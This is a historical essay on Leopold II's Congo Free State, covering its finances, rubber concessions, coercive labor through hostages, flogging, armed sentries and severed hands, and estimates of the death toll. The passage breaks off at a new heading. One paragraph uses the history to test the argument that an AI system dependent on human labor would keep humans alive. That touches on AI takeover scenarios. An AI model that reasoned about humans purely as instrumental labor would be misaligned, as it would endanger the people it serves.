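# The Congo Free State: why rulers who depended on Congolese labor still destroyed Congolese lives

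## What was the Congo Free State, and what did it need Congolese people for?

The Congo Free State was a colony in Central Africa that Leopold II, king of the Belgians, ruled from 1885 to 1908 as his personal possession, separately from Belgium. He answered to no parliament in governing it and never went there. The colony covered about 2.35 million square kilometres, more than seventy times the area of Belgium, and included all of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It lost money in its early years. Later it depended on income from wild rubber, which Congolese villagers gathered in the forest under threat of flogging, imprisonment and death, and the population fell steeply. In November 1908, after an international campaign against Leopold's rule, Belgium annexed the territory and renamed it the Belgian Congo.

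Leopold and his companies treated the Congolese with extreme brutality, even though they could get almost nothing out of the Congo without Congolese labor. They had few officials, little money and hardly any machinery, and the rubber that eventually made them rich grew wild across an enormous forest.

### How Leopold acquired the territory

Leopold had wanted a colony since before he became king in 1865, but Belgian politicians showed little interest, so he pursued one privately. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to a conference in Brussels and founded the International African Association, which he presented as a scientific and humanitarian body that would help end the slave trade. In 1878 he hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, who had just followed the Congo River to the Atlantic. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley built a road past the rapids of the lower river, set up stations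 and collected treaties in which local chiefs signed away their rights to the land. A French explorer in Leopold's service remarked that the chiefs did not understand a word of such treaties, and that the treaties mattered only in disputes between European powers.

The United States recognised Leopold's association as a government in April 1884. Germany followed, and other states did the same around the time of the Berlin Conference, which met from November 1884 to February 1885 to settle the rules for trade and new claims in Africa. Leopold got the Congo through separate treaties with each power, which the conference took note of, although people often say that the conference gave it to him. Lowes and Montero explain in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that the British, French and German governments went along because they wanted to avoid a conflict with one another over the region.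 In return, Leopold agreed to keep the Congo open to traders of every nation.

In April 1885, the Belgian parliament allowed King Leopold II to become sovereign of the new state, but only in a personal capacity. Belgium took on no obligation to pay for it.

### A state that could not pay its way

By 1885 Leopold had put 11.5 million francs into the project, according to *The trouble with tariffs* (De Roo, 2015), a study of the administration's internal correspondence. He needed income from the territory quickly, and the obvious source was a tax on trade. The Berlin agreement forbade import duties. It did permit export duties, contrary to what a number of historians have written, and the state introduced them in 1886.

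Export taxes brought in very little. The French held the opposite bank of the Congo and Ubangi rivers and taxed exports more lightly, so traders could take Free State goods across the water and export them as French produce. The administration could not police the border. In 1887 it stopped taxing exports from the Upper Congo, which covered nearly the whole colony. Two years later Edmond van Eetvelde, Leopold's chief adviser on the Congo, reported the state's finances to the king. According to De Roo, the state collected about 200,000 francs a year and, even with a grant of 920,000 from the king, had a yearly deficit of 2 million francs.

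Leopold turned to the Belgian government for money, and in the summer of 1890 parliament approved an interest-free loan of 25 million francs, with 5 million paid at once and 2 million a year for ten years. Belgium could annex the Congo at the end of the ten years, and until then the Free State could not borrow more without Belgian consent. A conference in Brussels in 1890 gave Leopold permission to tax imports, but in April 1892 he had to sign an agreement with France and Portugal that fixed the same duties in all three colonies for ten years. To get it, he gave up a planned 25 per cent duty on ivory and accepted 10 per cent. These agreements limited what he could borrow and tax, but he still controlled the land.

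### Rubber and the land decrees

The land became valuable at the right moment for Leopold. The air-filled rubber tire came into use around 1890, first on bicycles and later on cars, and manufacturers were also buying rubber for hoses and for insulating telegraph and telephone cables. Nobody had large rubber plantations yet. Most of the Congo's rubber came from *Landolphia*, a wild climbing vine that is easily damaged, and the forests of the upper Congo basin were full of it.

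In 1891 and 1892 Leopold issued a series of decrees that made this rubber his. An older decree had already claimed all "vacant" land for the state, meaning any land without a dwelling or a cultivated plot on it. That included the forests where people hunted and gathered, and fields they were leaving fallow. The new decrees extended the claim to whatever grew or lived on such land, above all rubber and ivory. By one estimate they put about 99 per cent of the country in the state's hands. In much of the country, villagers who cut vines in the forest and sold the rubber to passing traders, an ordinary business in 1890, were by 1892 selling the king's property.

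This broke the spirit of the promise Leopold had made about free trade, and the trading companies protested loudly. He gave them part of the country back, and the map that came out of it had several kinds of territory:

| Territory | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|
| State domain (*domaine privé*) | State officials, or companies to which the state granted concessions |
| Crown domain (*domaine de la couronne*), about 250,000 km² | Leopold personally |
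| "Closed area", mostly in the southeast | Nobody at first; most of it later went to the Katanga Company |
| The rest | Traders of any nation; the Kasai region in the south stayed open until 1902 |

A concession was a territory in which one company had the exclusive right to collect rubber and other forest products, and the power to make the inhabitants do the collecting. The two largest rubber concessions lay in the north and dated from 1892. Abir, short for the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, held the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers, and Anversoise held the basin of the Mongala. The contracts used river basins as boundaries because Europeans had seen so little of the interior. Abir's contract was to run for thirty years and Anversoise's for fifty, but both companies were gone by 1906.

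The state now owned nearly everything, but according to De Roo, Leopold lacked the funds and staff to exploit the domain himself, so he left most of the work of ruling and collecting to concession companies and local African rulers. He kept a claim on the profits. The state took only 2 per cent of what the companies earned, but Lowes and Montero describe Leopold himself as the majority stakeholder in both Abir and Anversoise. Belgium's financial elite was also involved. Deloof (2026), in *Belgian financial elites and destructive entrepreneurship in King Leopold’s Congo free state*, traced board memberships and found that almost all of the country's large financial firms had at least two directors who also sat on the boards of Congo companies. These directors knew how to look after an investment, which makes it harder to blame inexperience for what happened to the workforce.

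The state's finances recovered within a decade. Income from the domain rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901, roughly 120 times as much. *The Founding of the Congo Independent State*, an older history, gives the colony's total trade as $8 million in 1897 and $17 million in 1907. These figures can't be trusted to be exact, because the state published only a few budgets, meant to reassure outsiders, and Leopold ordered its financial records destroyed in 1906. But income and trade clearly grew, and rubber was clearly the cause. De Roo (2017), in *Taxation in the Congo Free State, an exceptional case*, examined the annual budgets and concluded that the system covered the colony's expenses only during a commodity boom. Without rubber, the Free State would have been insolvent again, as it was in 1889.

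### What Congolese people supplied

In 1900 about 3,000 Europeans lived in the Congo, only half of them Belgian. The state had between 700 and 1,500 officials at any time during the period, an average of one for every 1,500 to 3,500 square kilometres. They were based in small stations, mostly along the rivers, and had little control over the land in between. No census exists for these years, but if the population was around ten million, as the first Belgian census found in 1924, there were more than 3,000 inhabitants for every European.

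So few people could not have governed the Congo, let alone harvested it. Nearly everything they lived on or sold came from Congolese labor.

Rubber was the largest item. Collecting it took no training and almost no capital, and the companies shipped it out by river, so they didn't need to build roads. Lowes and Montero conclude that labor was the main input, and that an area's rubber yield depended on how many people worked there and how productive they were. When a company opened a post, its agents counted the adult men in the surrounding villages to decide how much rubber to demand.

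Villages had to supply food as well as rubber. A post in the forest had one or two European agents and many more armed African guards, and none of them farmed. The nearby villages had to feed them and keep the post in supplies. Much of this work fell to women, who did a large share of the farming and also had to feed their own families.

The Congo Free State depended on porters because rapids block the Congo River between the port of Matadi and Stanley Pool, the broad stretch of river where Kinshasa now stands. Above the rapids, the Congo and its tributaries form an excellent network of waterways through the interior, and by 1890 twenty-seven steamers were running there. Until a railway opened in 1898, the goods, guns and machine parts for the stations upstream had to go around the rapids overland, mostly on porters' heads and backs. Ivory and rubber came down the same way.

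Leopold needed Congolese people to force others to work, as well as to do the work itself. The Force Publique, the state's army, had grown to about 19,000 soldiers by the late 1890s and took more than half of the budget. Its officers were European, and a typical garrison had several dozen African soldiers under one or two of them. The first recruits had come largely from Zanzibar and West Africa, but the army drew more and more of its men from the Congo itself. In the villages, chiefs passed on the state's orders and enforced them. Some did so willingly and were rewarded with guns, while others complied because the companies replaced or killed chiefs who refused.

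Here, a ruler depends on a population when he cannot get what he wants without their work and has no substitute for it that he can afford. The people he depends on may or may not be able to turn his need to their own advantage. He may also be indifferent to any one of them, since a company that needs ten thousand gatherers may not notice the loss of one. Leopold did not need everyone equally. His income came disproportionately from the rubber forests, and for years his officials had little presence in some parts of the country.

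### Why he could not replace them

The inventory clearly establishes the first half of the definition. The second half, the lack of a substitute, needs more argument because employers in the 1890s could replace local workers with machines or with laborers shipped in from elsewhere, and both practices were common.

Machines could not gather wild rubber. The vines grew scattered through the forest, and someone had to walk to each one, cut it and collect the sap. As people used up the vines near the villages, the walks got longer. A plantation would have put the rubber in one place, but it would have needed many workers too, and the trees would have taken years to grow. Southeast Asian plantations of a different plant, the *Hevea* tree, undercut wild rubber only after 1910. Machines did replace people on one transport route, where the railway from Matadi to Stanley Pool took over from the porters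 who had walked around the rapids. The railway started with 25 million francs in capital, as much as the whole Belgian loan to the Free State, and took eight years to build.

The company building that railway tried to import workers, but many of them died or ran away. According to WordDisk's *Matadi Kinshasa Railway*, an encyclopedia entry, about 2,000 people were working on the line in 1892, and an average of 150 died each month from smallpox, dysentery, beriberi (a vitamin deficiency disease) and exhaustion. At that rate, deaths over a year would nearly equal the whole workforce. By the end of 1892, the company had recruited 7,000 people, of whom 3,500 had died or run away.

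News of this made recruiting harder, so Albert Thys, the businessman in charge, brought in men from Barbados in September 1892 and from China in November. When the Barbadians reached Matadi, they refused to leave the ships. Armed men forced them ashore, and seven people died. The New Zealand Herald's *Chinese Labour in the Congo District*, a one-sentence telegram from Brussels printed in January 1893, gives the number of Chinese as six hundred.

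The losses up to the end of 1892 indicate the conditions that awaited anyone Thys shipped in, but they do not measure how the Barbadians and the Chinese fared, since most fell on people recruited before those two groups arrived. A railway was also the easiest case for imported labor, because the work lay along a single line that began at a seaport, where a company could land its men, house them together and bring up food. Rubber was spread across hundreds of thousands of square kilometres of forest that few outsiders could navigate. To replace the gatherers, Leopold would have had to bring in many times six hundred people, feed them from villages that he was also emptying of workers, and teach them about a forest that the inhabitants already knew. Soldiers and guards were a partial exception. They often came from far away, since the companies preferred armed men with no ties to the villages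 they watched, but they made other people collect rubber rather than collecting it themselves.

By the mid-1890s, Leopold's dependence on the Congolese was therefore unusually complete. Rubber kept his state solvent, only the inhabitants could gather it, and he had no other workforce in reserve. Yet the companies wore out and killed the people they depended on, even though self-interest alone should have given them and Leopold reason to keep those people alive. Workers who died could deliver no more rubber, those who were starving delivered less, and Leopold's partners held contracts that were meant to run for decades.

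People now expect the same of artificial intelligence. They argue that an AI system that still needed humans to run its power stations and make its chips would have good reason to keep those humans alive and well. Whether the Congo is evidence against this argument depends on why Leopold's need for workers did so little to protect them.

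## How was rubber extracted from people who did not want to gather it?

Abir's agents set each man a weight of rubber to deliver every two weeks and put armed guards in his village to enforce the quota. If he fell short, they might lock up him, his wife or his chief. If a whole village fell short, they might send in riflemen. The law required the company to pay for the rubber, but it paid far too little to persuade anyone to go into the forest. Anversoise and Leopold's own officials in the state domain used much the same methods.

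### The two inquiries

Most of the detail comes from two official investigations. In *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma Respecting the Administration*, Casement (1904) reported to the British government on a journey he made through the interior in the summer of 1903, when he was consul at Boma, the colony's capital. He travelled in a private steam launch, deliberately visited some villages unannounced, and weighed and priced things wherever he could. He could also compare parts of the river with what he had seen there in 1887. His main weakness as a witness on the rubber companies is that he saw only one district of the Abir concession, Bongandanga, and a stretch of river just outside it.

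Casement could not check much of what villagers told him, and he usually said so. In a village upriver from the state post at Coquilhatville, people told him they had sold their own children to pay a fine that an officer had imposed because they failed to deliver some chickens. He found two of the children nearby, a small boy and a girl of about ten, and arranged for both to go home.

Leopold himself appointed the other investigators in July 1904, a three-member Commission of Inquiry made up of a senior Belgian prosecutor, the president of the Free State's own appeal court and a Swiss lawyer. They arrived in October 1904 and stayed four and a half months. On the upper river they held public hearings for up to eight hours a day and took statements from several hundred people. Local interpreters translated what Congolese witnesses said, and missionaries or state agents checked the translations.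 The Commission could summon witnesses and demand official files, and it read copies of the companies' letters. It reported in October 1905. A few months later, Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Administration* summarised the findings in English for the Baptist Missionary Society and added critical notes, many of them from missionaries in the Congo.

The commissioners admired the state's railway and steamers, thought the Congolese idle by nature, and accepted that the state had a right to make people work. Because these views inclined them to defend the state, their confirmation of abuses carries more weight than their excuses. They left the witnesses' statements out of their report, but the Congo Reform Association, a British campaign group, published some of them in *Evidence laid before the Congo Commission of Inquiry* (1905), a 96-page collection.

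The testimony could overstate or understate what happened. The commissioners suspected exaggeration because witnesses believed their testimony would decide whether the rubber quota was kept. But testifying was also dangerous. According to Macalpine's notes, the authorities seized and deported several people who had testified at Baringa, officially because they were behind with their rubber. They kept other witnesses at Boma for eight months for the trial of an officer, and several of them died there.

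### Two weeks at a rubber post

Abir at first required each man on a post's list to supply 4 kg of dry rubber every fortnight, or 104 kg a year. To meet the fortnightly quota, he had to bring in about 8 kg of wet rubber. Quotas varied because agents and district officials set them more or less as they liked. By 1903 the quota at Bongandanga was 3 kg, and the Commission found quotas of 2 to 9 kg in different parts of the country.

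Sentries escorted the men to the edge of the forest. The Abir concession had only about one vine to an acre, and the nearest ones were gone. The gatherers Casement questioned had to walk two days before they could start. When a man found a good vine, he cut into the bark and put a pot under the cut to catch the latex. If the vine hung high, he had to climb a tree and hold the pot in place, sometimes for a whole day. Much of the forest was swamp. He slept in a shelter of branches, without his wife or his usual food, and the Commission listed wild animals among the dangers.

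The latex was runny and had to set before gatherers could carry it home, so many men smeared it on their arms, chest and thighs and let it dry. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), a history of the Free State, Adam Hochschild quotes a Force Publique officer who wrote in 1892 that pulling it off the hairy parts of the body hurt, at least the first few times.

Estimates of the time this took differ. The gatherers Casement described were away for five or six days each fortnight, not counting the trip to deliver the rubber. The Commission found that men were home for only two or three days between trips, which on a two-week cycle means eleven or twelve days away. A man who spent ten days of each fortnight on rubber, a figure between the two estimates, had four left for farming, hunting, repairing his house and resting.

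In September 1903 the Free State assured the British government that it asked for no more than forty hours of work a month, and a decree that November made forty hours the legal maximum. Even the lowest estimate of the work, five eight-hour days every fortnight, comes to about 87 hours a month, and a man two days' walk into the forest couldn't go home at the end of his eight hours.

Casement reached Bongandanga on 29 August 1903, during the fortnightly rubber delivery, which the agents called a market. Sentries had marched in 242 men, each with his basket, from a district about 20 miles away. Some of the guards held spare cartridges between their fingers, ready to load. One of the two European agents sat on his verandah and weighed each man's rubber. Men whose baskets passed went on to a shed to cut up the rubber. Another 80 to 100 men were already working there under guard. One man's basket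 was too light. Sentries dragged him away and forced him to the ground, and when he struggled, one of them hit him in the mouth.

A man received a machete or a knife with a nine-inch blade for a full basket. A smaller amount earned a shorter knife or a string of beads, and sometimes a little salt. Casement worked out the exchange for three gatherers he followed home. Together they had brought in at least 7 kg of rubber, worth about 50 francs in Europe, and received goods worth a little over 2 francs locally. In 1897 the company paid 0.25 francs for each kilogram and spent 1.35 francs in all, including transport and duty. It could sell that kilogram for up to 10 francs. A man who met the full quota for a year would have given up rubber worth as much as 1,040 francs for 26 francs' worth of goods.

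Few men can have met the quota of 104 kg a year. Abir listed about 47,000 gatherers in 1906, who would have produced nearly 4,900 tons a year at that rate, yet Casement put the company's output in a good year at 600 to 800 tons. Some of the gap is due to lower quotas, and the figures come from different years, but the gap is much too large for these to explain it fully. The Commission described the amount demanded as a maximum that people rarely reached. If so, people usually fell short, and an agent who wanted to punish a man could nearly always find grounds.

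Casement asked the company agents by what right they made villagers gather rubber. Some said the rubber was a tax, but a private company collected it, entered it in the accounts as trade and paid dividends out of it. Others said it was trade, but there was only one buyer and the sellers could not refuse. The company also claimed to own the rubber already, so it could hardly be buying it. The agents then said the knives and beads they gave in return must be wages. When Casement asked whether the men had contracts, as wage workers should, the agents said the men were not employees but free villagers performing a public duty, which amounted to calling the rubber a tax again.

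### Hostages and prisoners

When a man failed to bring in enough rubber, sentries commonly took his wife hostage. At a village just outside the Abir concession, Casement found two sentries from another company, La Lulanga, guarding fifteen women in an open shed. Five had babies at the breast and three were about to give birth. The senior sentry said he was holding eleven of the women until their husbands brought in enough rubber, and the other four because of a quarrel between two villages. Casement asked why he hadn't arrested the husbands instead, since gathering rubber was men's work. The sentry replied that this would leave nobody to gather it, and that a man who wanted his wife back worked quickly. At nightfall the guards tied the women together by the neck or the ankle.

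The sentry's answer is the plainest evidence of how the need for labor shaped the violence. He left the men free because the company needed them in the forest, and held their wives in the shed because it could do without the women for a few weeks.

Agents did not always follow this logic. At Bongandanga they locked up men who brought in too little rubber, and on a later visit Casement counted fifteen men and youths making mats there to work off what they owed. Unwilling gatherers also had to carry in tree trunks for the agent's new house. Casement saw 33 of these trunks and thought each weighed at least half a ton.

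The state's own rules forbade taking hostages, but a semi-official handbook for Europeans in the Congo, quoted by Hochschild, explained how to do it. When villagers hid in the forest, it advised watching the gardens around their village, because they would have to come back for food. Once the Europeans had enough captives, they were to choose an old woman, give her a present and send her to the chief to open negotiations. The commissioners described soldiers using a similar method. A detachment would find a village deserted, settle in it or in the nearby fields, and wait for hunger to drive the inhabitants back in ones and twos. The soldiers arrested them as they came and made them find the chief.

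Every Abir post had a prison, which the agents openly called the *maison des otages*, or hostage house. Somerville Gilchrist, a missionary, looked inside one at Mompono and found a low round hut full of starving women and children. He recalled, in Macalpine's notes, a woman who told him she had given birth two days earlier and had had nothing to eat. The 1899 records of the posts at Bongandanga and Mompono list three to ten prisoner deaths a day. Apologists told the Commission that women were no worse off in detention than at home. The commissioners repeated this claim, but also concluded that many prisoners lacked basic necessities and that a considerable number died.

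Later, agents often imprisoned the chief of a village that had fallen behind. In July 1902 a single Abir post was holding 44 chiefs. This saved the agent much work, because a chief who feared prison would put pressure on his own people. Casement saw this pressure on Lake Tumba, in the state domain, where villages had to deliver food instead of rubber. He offered six young men at Ikoko good wages to cut wood for his launch, and more volunteered than he needed. The chief threatened to have them tied up. He said he could not spare anybody, because he owed the state 600 rations of fish every week and officials had flogged him more than once when he failed to deliver. Casement admitted that this was reasonable, and took the men only after promising the chief money to hire others to fish.

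The state official in charge of that area detained one man for every ten missing rations, so a village that owed 200 rations and brought in 180 lost two men. He usually took whoever was nearest, whether or not they were at fault, and the village then had fewer people to catch the next week's fish. On another occasion, an officer went to a village that was three weeks late with its fish and seized ten men and eight canoes. He released the men after the village delivered fish and paid a fine, but four of them died on the way home or soon afterwards, and he kept the better canoes. A neighbour pointed out to Casement that the village needed both the men and the canoes to catch fish.

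The same pressure could wear down a chief. Near Coquilhatville, Casement met a man in his early twenties whom the state had made chief of a settlement against his will after his brother escaped from prison. He told Casement what the settlement owed, and people who knew the district confirmed his figures. Each week the settlement, which had eight men, had to hand over bread, fish, roofing mats and firewood worth 132 francs at local prices, and the state paid about 21 francs for them. After one shortage the state fined the village, and the young man raised part of his share by pawning his nephew, a boy of about seven. He had asked several times to stop being chief. By the time Casement came back down the river, officials had locked up two more people from the settlement.

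Chiefs lost their authority as well as their freedom. One missionary saw respected men tied together by the neck, cutting grass under the guard of armed boys. Some of the effects have lasted. Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the old Anversoise concession, and compared those whose families came from inside the former concessions with those whose families came from outside. Chiefs in villages inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or to settle disputes. The companies had put obedient men in charge and turned some of their families into ruling lines, which may explain these differences.

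### The whip

Agents used the *chicotte*, a whip of dried hippopotamus hide, on gatherers who brought too little rubber, and there are reports of floggings of up to 200 lashes. At some posts they also tied men to platforms facing the sun or burned them with gum from the copal tree. No law allowed an official to flog a villager for a missed delivery, but according to the commissioners, hardly anyone disputed that agents at the Abir posts they visited did so habitually. Company men on the Lulonga river admitted that they were still using the whip regularly during the Commission's visit.

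A man who recovered from a flogging could go back to the forest, and flogging cost almost nothing. It also discouraged complaints. One man on Lake Tumba told Casement that an official had kept his canoe, which he had bought for 100 francs. When Casement suggested reporting this, the man lifted his cloth to show his scars and replied, "If I complained I should only get more of these."

### Sentries

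This system depended on armed guards in the villages. A typical Abir post had between 65 and 100 village sentries with muzzle-loading guns, and another 25 to 80 men who lived at the post and carried modern breech-loading Albini rifles. By 1903 the company had 49 posts and 58 European agents. If all the posts were typical, it had between 4,400 and 8,800 armed men, or roughly 75 to 150 for each agent. The regulations allowed 25 rifles per post, so the largest garrisons had about three times the legal number. Casement's rough guess was that the whole colony had at least 10,000 village guards.

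Many of the village sentries were former slaves. They sent men out to the forest, brought them to the post on delivery day, and reported or punished anyone who stayed behind, though their official job was to stop people from damaging the vines. Sentries earned about as much as the post's workmen, who got about 36 francs a year in salt, machetes, a blanket and trade goods. The company could dock half a sentry's pay for failing to enforce the quota, or have him flogged and imprisoned. The job was still popular, because a sentry could take whatever food and women he wanted. Many left after a year with five or six wives, whom they sold.

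Sentries ruled the villages where they were posted. In the settlement where he found the fifteen women, Casement couldn't buy a chicken without going through the sentries. When he invited the chief to talk in the evening, the senior sentry interrupted and answered the questions himself. Casement asked whether the villagers fished in the river nearby, and the sentry said they had no time because they had to get rubber. A soldier posted in another village told Casement he had signed up for three terms because the rubber quota had made his own district unsafe, and he preferred "to be with the hunters rather than with the hunted."

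No one can establish how many people the sentries killed, and the witnesses' figures are only a rough guide. Several chiefs around Baringa brought the Commission bundles of sticks, with one stick for each of their people whom sentries had killed, and one chief put the total for his village at 120 over the past few years. The commissioners were wary of these counts. But they also had a document from Abir's director, which recorded that villagers had killed or wounded 142 of the company's sentries in the first seven months of 1905. They assumed that most of these attacks were reprisals, and took the number as a sign of how much fighting the sentries had caused. The director did not defend the sentries' conduct, but he called the sentry "a necessary evil."

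### Expeditions

When a village refused outright or killed a sentry, Abir could call on the state police commander at Basankusu, who had soldiers and river steamers. He was the only state official stationed in the concession, and in the Commission's judgment he saw his job as putting down revolts and getting people back to work. He had never reported the company for breaking the law. Company agents also led their own raids, which was illegal, and most of the Europeans in prison at Boma when the Commission visited were there for that.

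The orders for an expedition were usually vague. An officer might be told only to recall a village to its duty, or to punish it. The commissioners disapproved of what they read in the reports that officers wrote afterwards. Some operations had begun only because a delivery was late, and the reports gave no sign that the villagers had resisted, yet they described surprise attacks, enemies killed, booty and prisoners of war. The officers who forwarded these reports commented on the order of march but seldom asked whether the soldiers had had any reason to shoot.

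One such expedition took place near Bolobo at the end of 1900, because some villages had been slow to send in goats and chickens. Casement collected the local account. Soldiers went through fourteen small villages and killed sixteen people, among them three women and a boy of five. A seventeenth person disappeared. The soldiers left with 48 goats and 225 chickens, and took ten prisoners, whom relatives could buy back with more goats. In this case there was an inquiry. The villagers claimed 71,730 brass rods, the local currency, for the dead and for their losses, and received about 18,000. The money came from a fine on the officer responsible, who stayed in charge of the district for some time afterwards.

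Force on this scale produced rubber, but not everywhere and not indefinitely. Around Lake Tumba the state began demanding rubber in 1893 and needed several hundred soldiers to get it. After four or five years of almost continuous fighting, it gave up on rubber and asked for food and copal gum instead. When Casement visited, the post there operated with nineteen soldiers.

### Cartridges and severed hands

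Soldiers and sentries often went out without their officers, who could not see what they shot at. Cartridges were expensive to bring to the upper Congo and useful for hunting, so officers wanted proof that the men had not wasted them. A state officer from the Momboyo river explained his method to some acquaintances, one of whom recorded it in a diary that Casement later copied. Each time a corporal went out for rubber, he received cartridges. He had to return the unused ones and bring back a right hand for each one he had used.

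A severed hand was supposed to prove that a bullet had killed someone, but it proved only that someone had cut off a hand. The officer admitted that soldiers who had missed, or had shot an antelope for dinner, sometimes cut a hand from a living person to account for the cartridge.

This is second-hand evidence, and the officer had died by the time Casement read about him. The diarist also noted that the state had used 6,000 cartridges on the Momboyo in six months, and concluded that its men had killed or mutilated at least 6,000 people. That follows only if the soldiers obeyed the rule every time. Casement heard a similar story about one of the large companies, which had supposedly used 72,000 cartridges in about three years producing rubber. He had not seen the letters, however, and said he could not vouch for the story.

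The evidence for the practice itself is better. Missionaries and villagers at Ikoko told the Commission that around 1895 they had seen a soldiers' canoe carrying a basket of twelve to twenty severed hands to the state post at Bikoro. A missionary named Clark had seen another canoe carrying hands that looked smoked. He also complained to the district officer that sentries had shot some people from Ikoko and taken him the hands as proof, including those of small children, which accounted for three of the hands. In 1903 a state official on the lake told Casement that men whose hands the soldiers had cut off still came to see him.

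Whether soldiers deliberately mutilated living people, and on whose orders, was harder to settle. The Commission saw six people who had lost a hand or a foot. One had lost his hand while hunting. Three said that they had fallen wounded in an attack and that a soldier or sentry had taken them for dead. Sentries had mutilated the other two, a boy of about ten and a woman, for the copper rings they were wearing. The commissioners concluded that soldiers were keeping up an old custom of taking trophies from the dead, which some white officers had probably tolerated at first. They attributed the mutilation of living people to mistakes or robbery, and found no case of a European ordering mutilation as a punishment for missing rubber.

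Missionaries who had been in the country for years disputed the claim about custom. They had seen skulls and jawbones displayed as trophies, and necklaces of teeth, but never hands, and they thought the sentries had started the practice to satisfy their employers. A mistake doesn't explain every case either. Casement met a young man who had lost both hands after soldiers held them against a tree and beat them off with rifle butts. A boy of eleven or twelve had been conscious while a soldier cut off his right hand, but had kept still for fear of being killed. In both cases, Casement was told that white officers had been with the soldiers, and he was given the officers' names. The Commission also accepted that a man called Mola had lost both hands because soldiers had ill-treated him.

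Historians still disagree about how much of this was policy. Hochschild attributes the severed hands to deliberate policy. David Van Reybrouck, in *Congo* (2010), stresses that soldiers took most of them from corpses to account for their bullets, and that the popular image of hands cut off as a routine penalty is misleading. The two views are close, because officers who demanded a hand for every cartridge were following a policy that gave their men a reason to mutilate living people, even if they never ordered it.

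Leopold reportedly saw a cartoon of himself cutting off African hands and called the idea idiotic, because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. Hochschild attributes the remark to the recollection of one of the king's military aides, so it is weak evidence of what Leopold believed, but his finances did depend on Congolese labor.

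## How many people died, and of what?

Nobody knows how many people died because of Leopold's rule. No one counted the population when his rule began in 1885, and the first census, which found about 10 million people, came in 1924, sixteen years after Belgium took over. Estimates of the population decline between those two dates range from about 1 million to 10 million, and over the past two decades several historians and demographers have moved towards lower figures. Most of the decline probably came from disease, hunger and a fall in births rather than from killing.

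### Early guesses

Estimating the decline requires a population figure for 1885, and the early figures are very weak. Stanley estimated 27 million, which according to Kivilu (1974) he extrapolated from 806,300 people. He knew the country mainly from the river, so his total was too high if people lived more densely on the banks than in the forest behind them. E. D. Morel, who led the British campaign against Leopold, wrote of 20 million. The historians Louis and Stengers later dismissed the early population figures as "wild guesses" and Morel's attempt to calculate the losses as imagination.

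Other contemporaries guessed at the losses. Casement reportedly thought the population had fallen by 3 million, which the historian Neal Ascherson considers almost certainly too low. Mark Twain wrote of 10 million deaths, long before there was a census to check the figure against.

The most influential guess came from the Permanent Commission for the Protection of Natives, which advised the colonial government. In 1919 it declared that it was no exaggeration to say the population as a whole had fallen by half, though its members had no census either. Sanderson (2000), in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, examined how Belgians of the period formed such opinions. Of the 154 colonial texts he collected on the Congo's population, published between 1885 and 1955, 79 cited no source, including 15 of the 21 from before 1920.

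Nearly half of the texts described depopulation, and only 15 described growth. Most of the writers whose profession Sanderson could identify were doctors, missionaries and officials, and many had lived in the Congo for years, so their agreement is some evidence that the population fell, but poor evidence of how far. In 1947, after more than twenty years of Belgian censuses, the Belgian writer Malengreau still complained that his countrymen discussed the subject much as blind people would discuss colours. This suggests that the figure of 10 million for 1924 is also only approximate.

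### Hochschild's 10 million

The best-known estimate, a loss of 10 million people, comes from Adam Hochschild. He started with the commission's estimate that the population had fallen by half. He found support for it in local research by Jan Vansina, a historian of the Congo, and others, who had used police and church records, diaries, genealogies and oral traditions. He then applied the fraction to the 1924 census. If the 10 million people in that census were half of the original population, there had once been 20 million.

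The result depends heavily on the fraction of the population assumed lost. If a population loses a share *f* and *P* people remain, the loss is *P* × *f* / (1 − *f*). With 10 million remaining, a loss of one half means 10 million people, one third means 5 million, one quarter means 3.3 million and one tenth means 1.1 million. Hochschild based his fraction largely on the rubber provinces, where losses were likely to be heaviest, and applied it to the whole country.

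His figure also covers about forty years, from 1880 to around 1920, which include more than a decade of Belgian rule, the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic. People who repeat the figure often don't mention the period it covers. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, quotes the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, who claimed that the population fell by half in the twenty-one years of Leopold's abuses. That would require a decline of about 3.3 per cent a year, nearly twice the rate implied by a halving between 1885 and 1924.

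Hochschild's 1998 estimate had scholarly support. The demographer Léon de Saint Moulin had estimated that the population fell from between 15 and 20 million around 1885 to 10 million around 1925, and Sanderson wrote in 2000 that specialists generally accepted that it had halved. The Congolese historian Isidore Ndaywel è Nziem gave a higher death toll of about 13 million. About ten years later he lowered this to a population loss of 5 to 10 million, spread over roughly half a century and with many causes besides massacres.

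Vansina also revised his earlier estimate that the population had fallen by half. In *Being Colonized* (2010), a study of the Kuba kingdom in the Kasai region, he concluded that the Kuba population had grown during the first two decades of Leopold's rule and then fallen by a quarter between 1900 and 1919, mainly because of disease. He argued that figures from the rubber provinces could not be extended to the whole country. The Kasai stayed open to competing traders until 1902, so the timing of the decline fits the view that the rubber monopoly caused much of it, but epidemics arrived in the same years.

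Economists who write about the concessions often repeat the figure of 10 million deaths. They take it from historians, so their papers add no independent evidence for it, even if their own data on the concessions are good.

### Working backwards from later surveys

Sanderson eventually tried a different method in his doctoral thesis, *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*. If a population's birth and death rates stay constant for long enough, the proportions of children, adults and old people settle into a fixed pattern. Published model tables list the pattern for each combination of rates, so demographers can infer the rates from a population's age structure. Sanderson matched the ages and sexes recorded in colonial censuses and surveys to these tables and inferred death rates for 1937 to 1956. These were higher than colonial sources had claimed.

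He then projected the population backward from 1955 to 1885. To go back one year, the demographer adds the people who died during it and subtracts the babies born during it, with a correction for migration. But the reconstructed death rates begin in 1937, so the projection has to rest on assumptions about the rubber years. Deaths in 1900 show up in a survey of the 1950s only indirectly, because the people who died had no more children.

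In 2020 Sanderson published three scenarios of the population decline. He put the 1885 population at 10 to 15 million and concluded that a fall of 1 to 5 million was demographically possible. He thought the low end the most reasonable and the high end extreme but not impossible. He considered a starting population of 20 million implausible.

Manning, however, projected Africa's population backward and arrived at about 150 million people in 1850, roughly 50 per cent more than earlier estimates. If historians have underestimated the Congo's population to the same degree, a high starting figure is more plausible. But his estimate covers the whole continent, at a date thirty-five years before the Free State existed, and the Congo basin could still have been thinly settled.

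### What the estimates require

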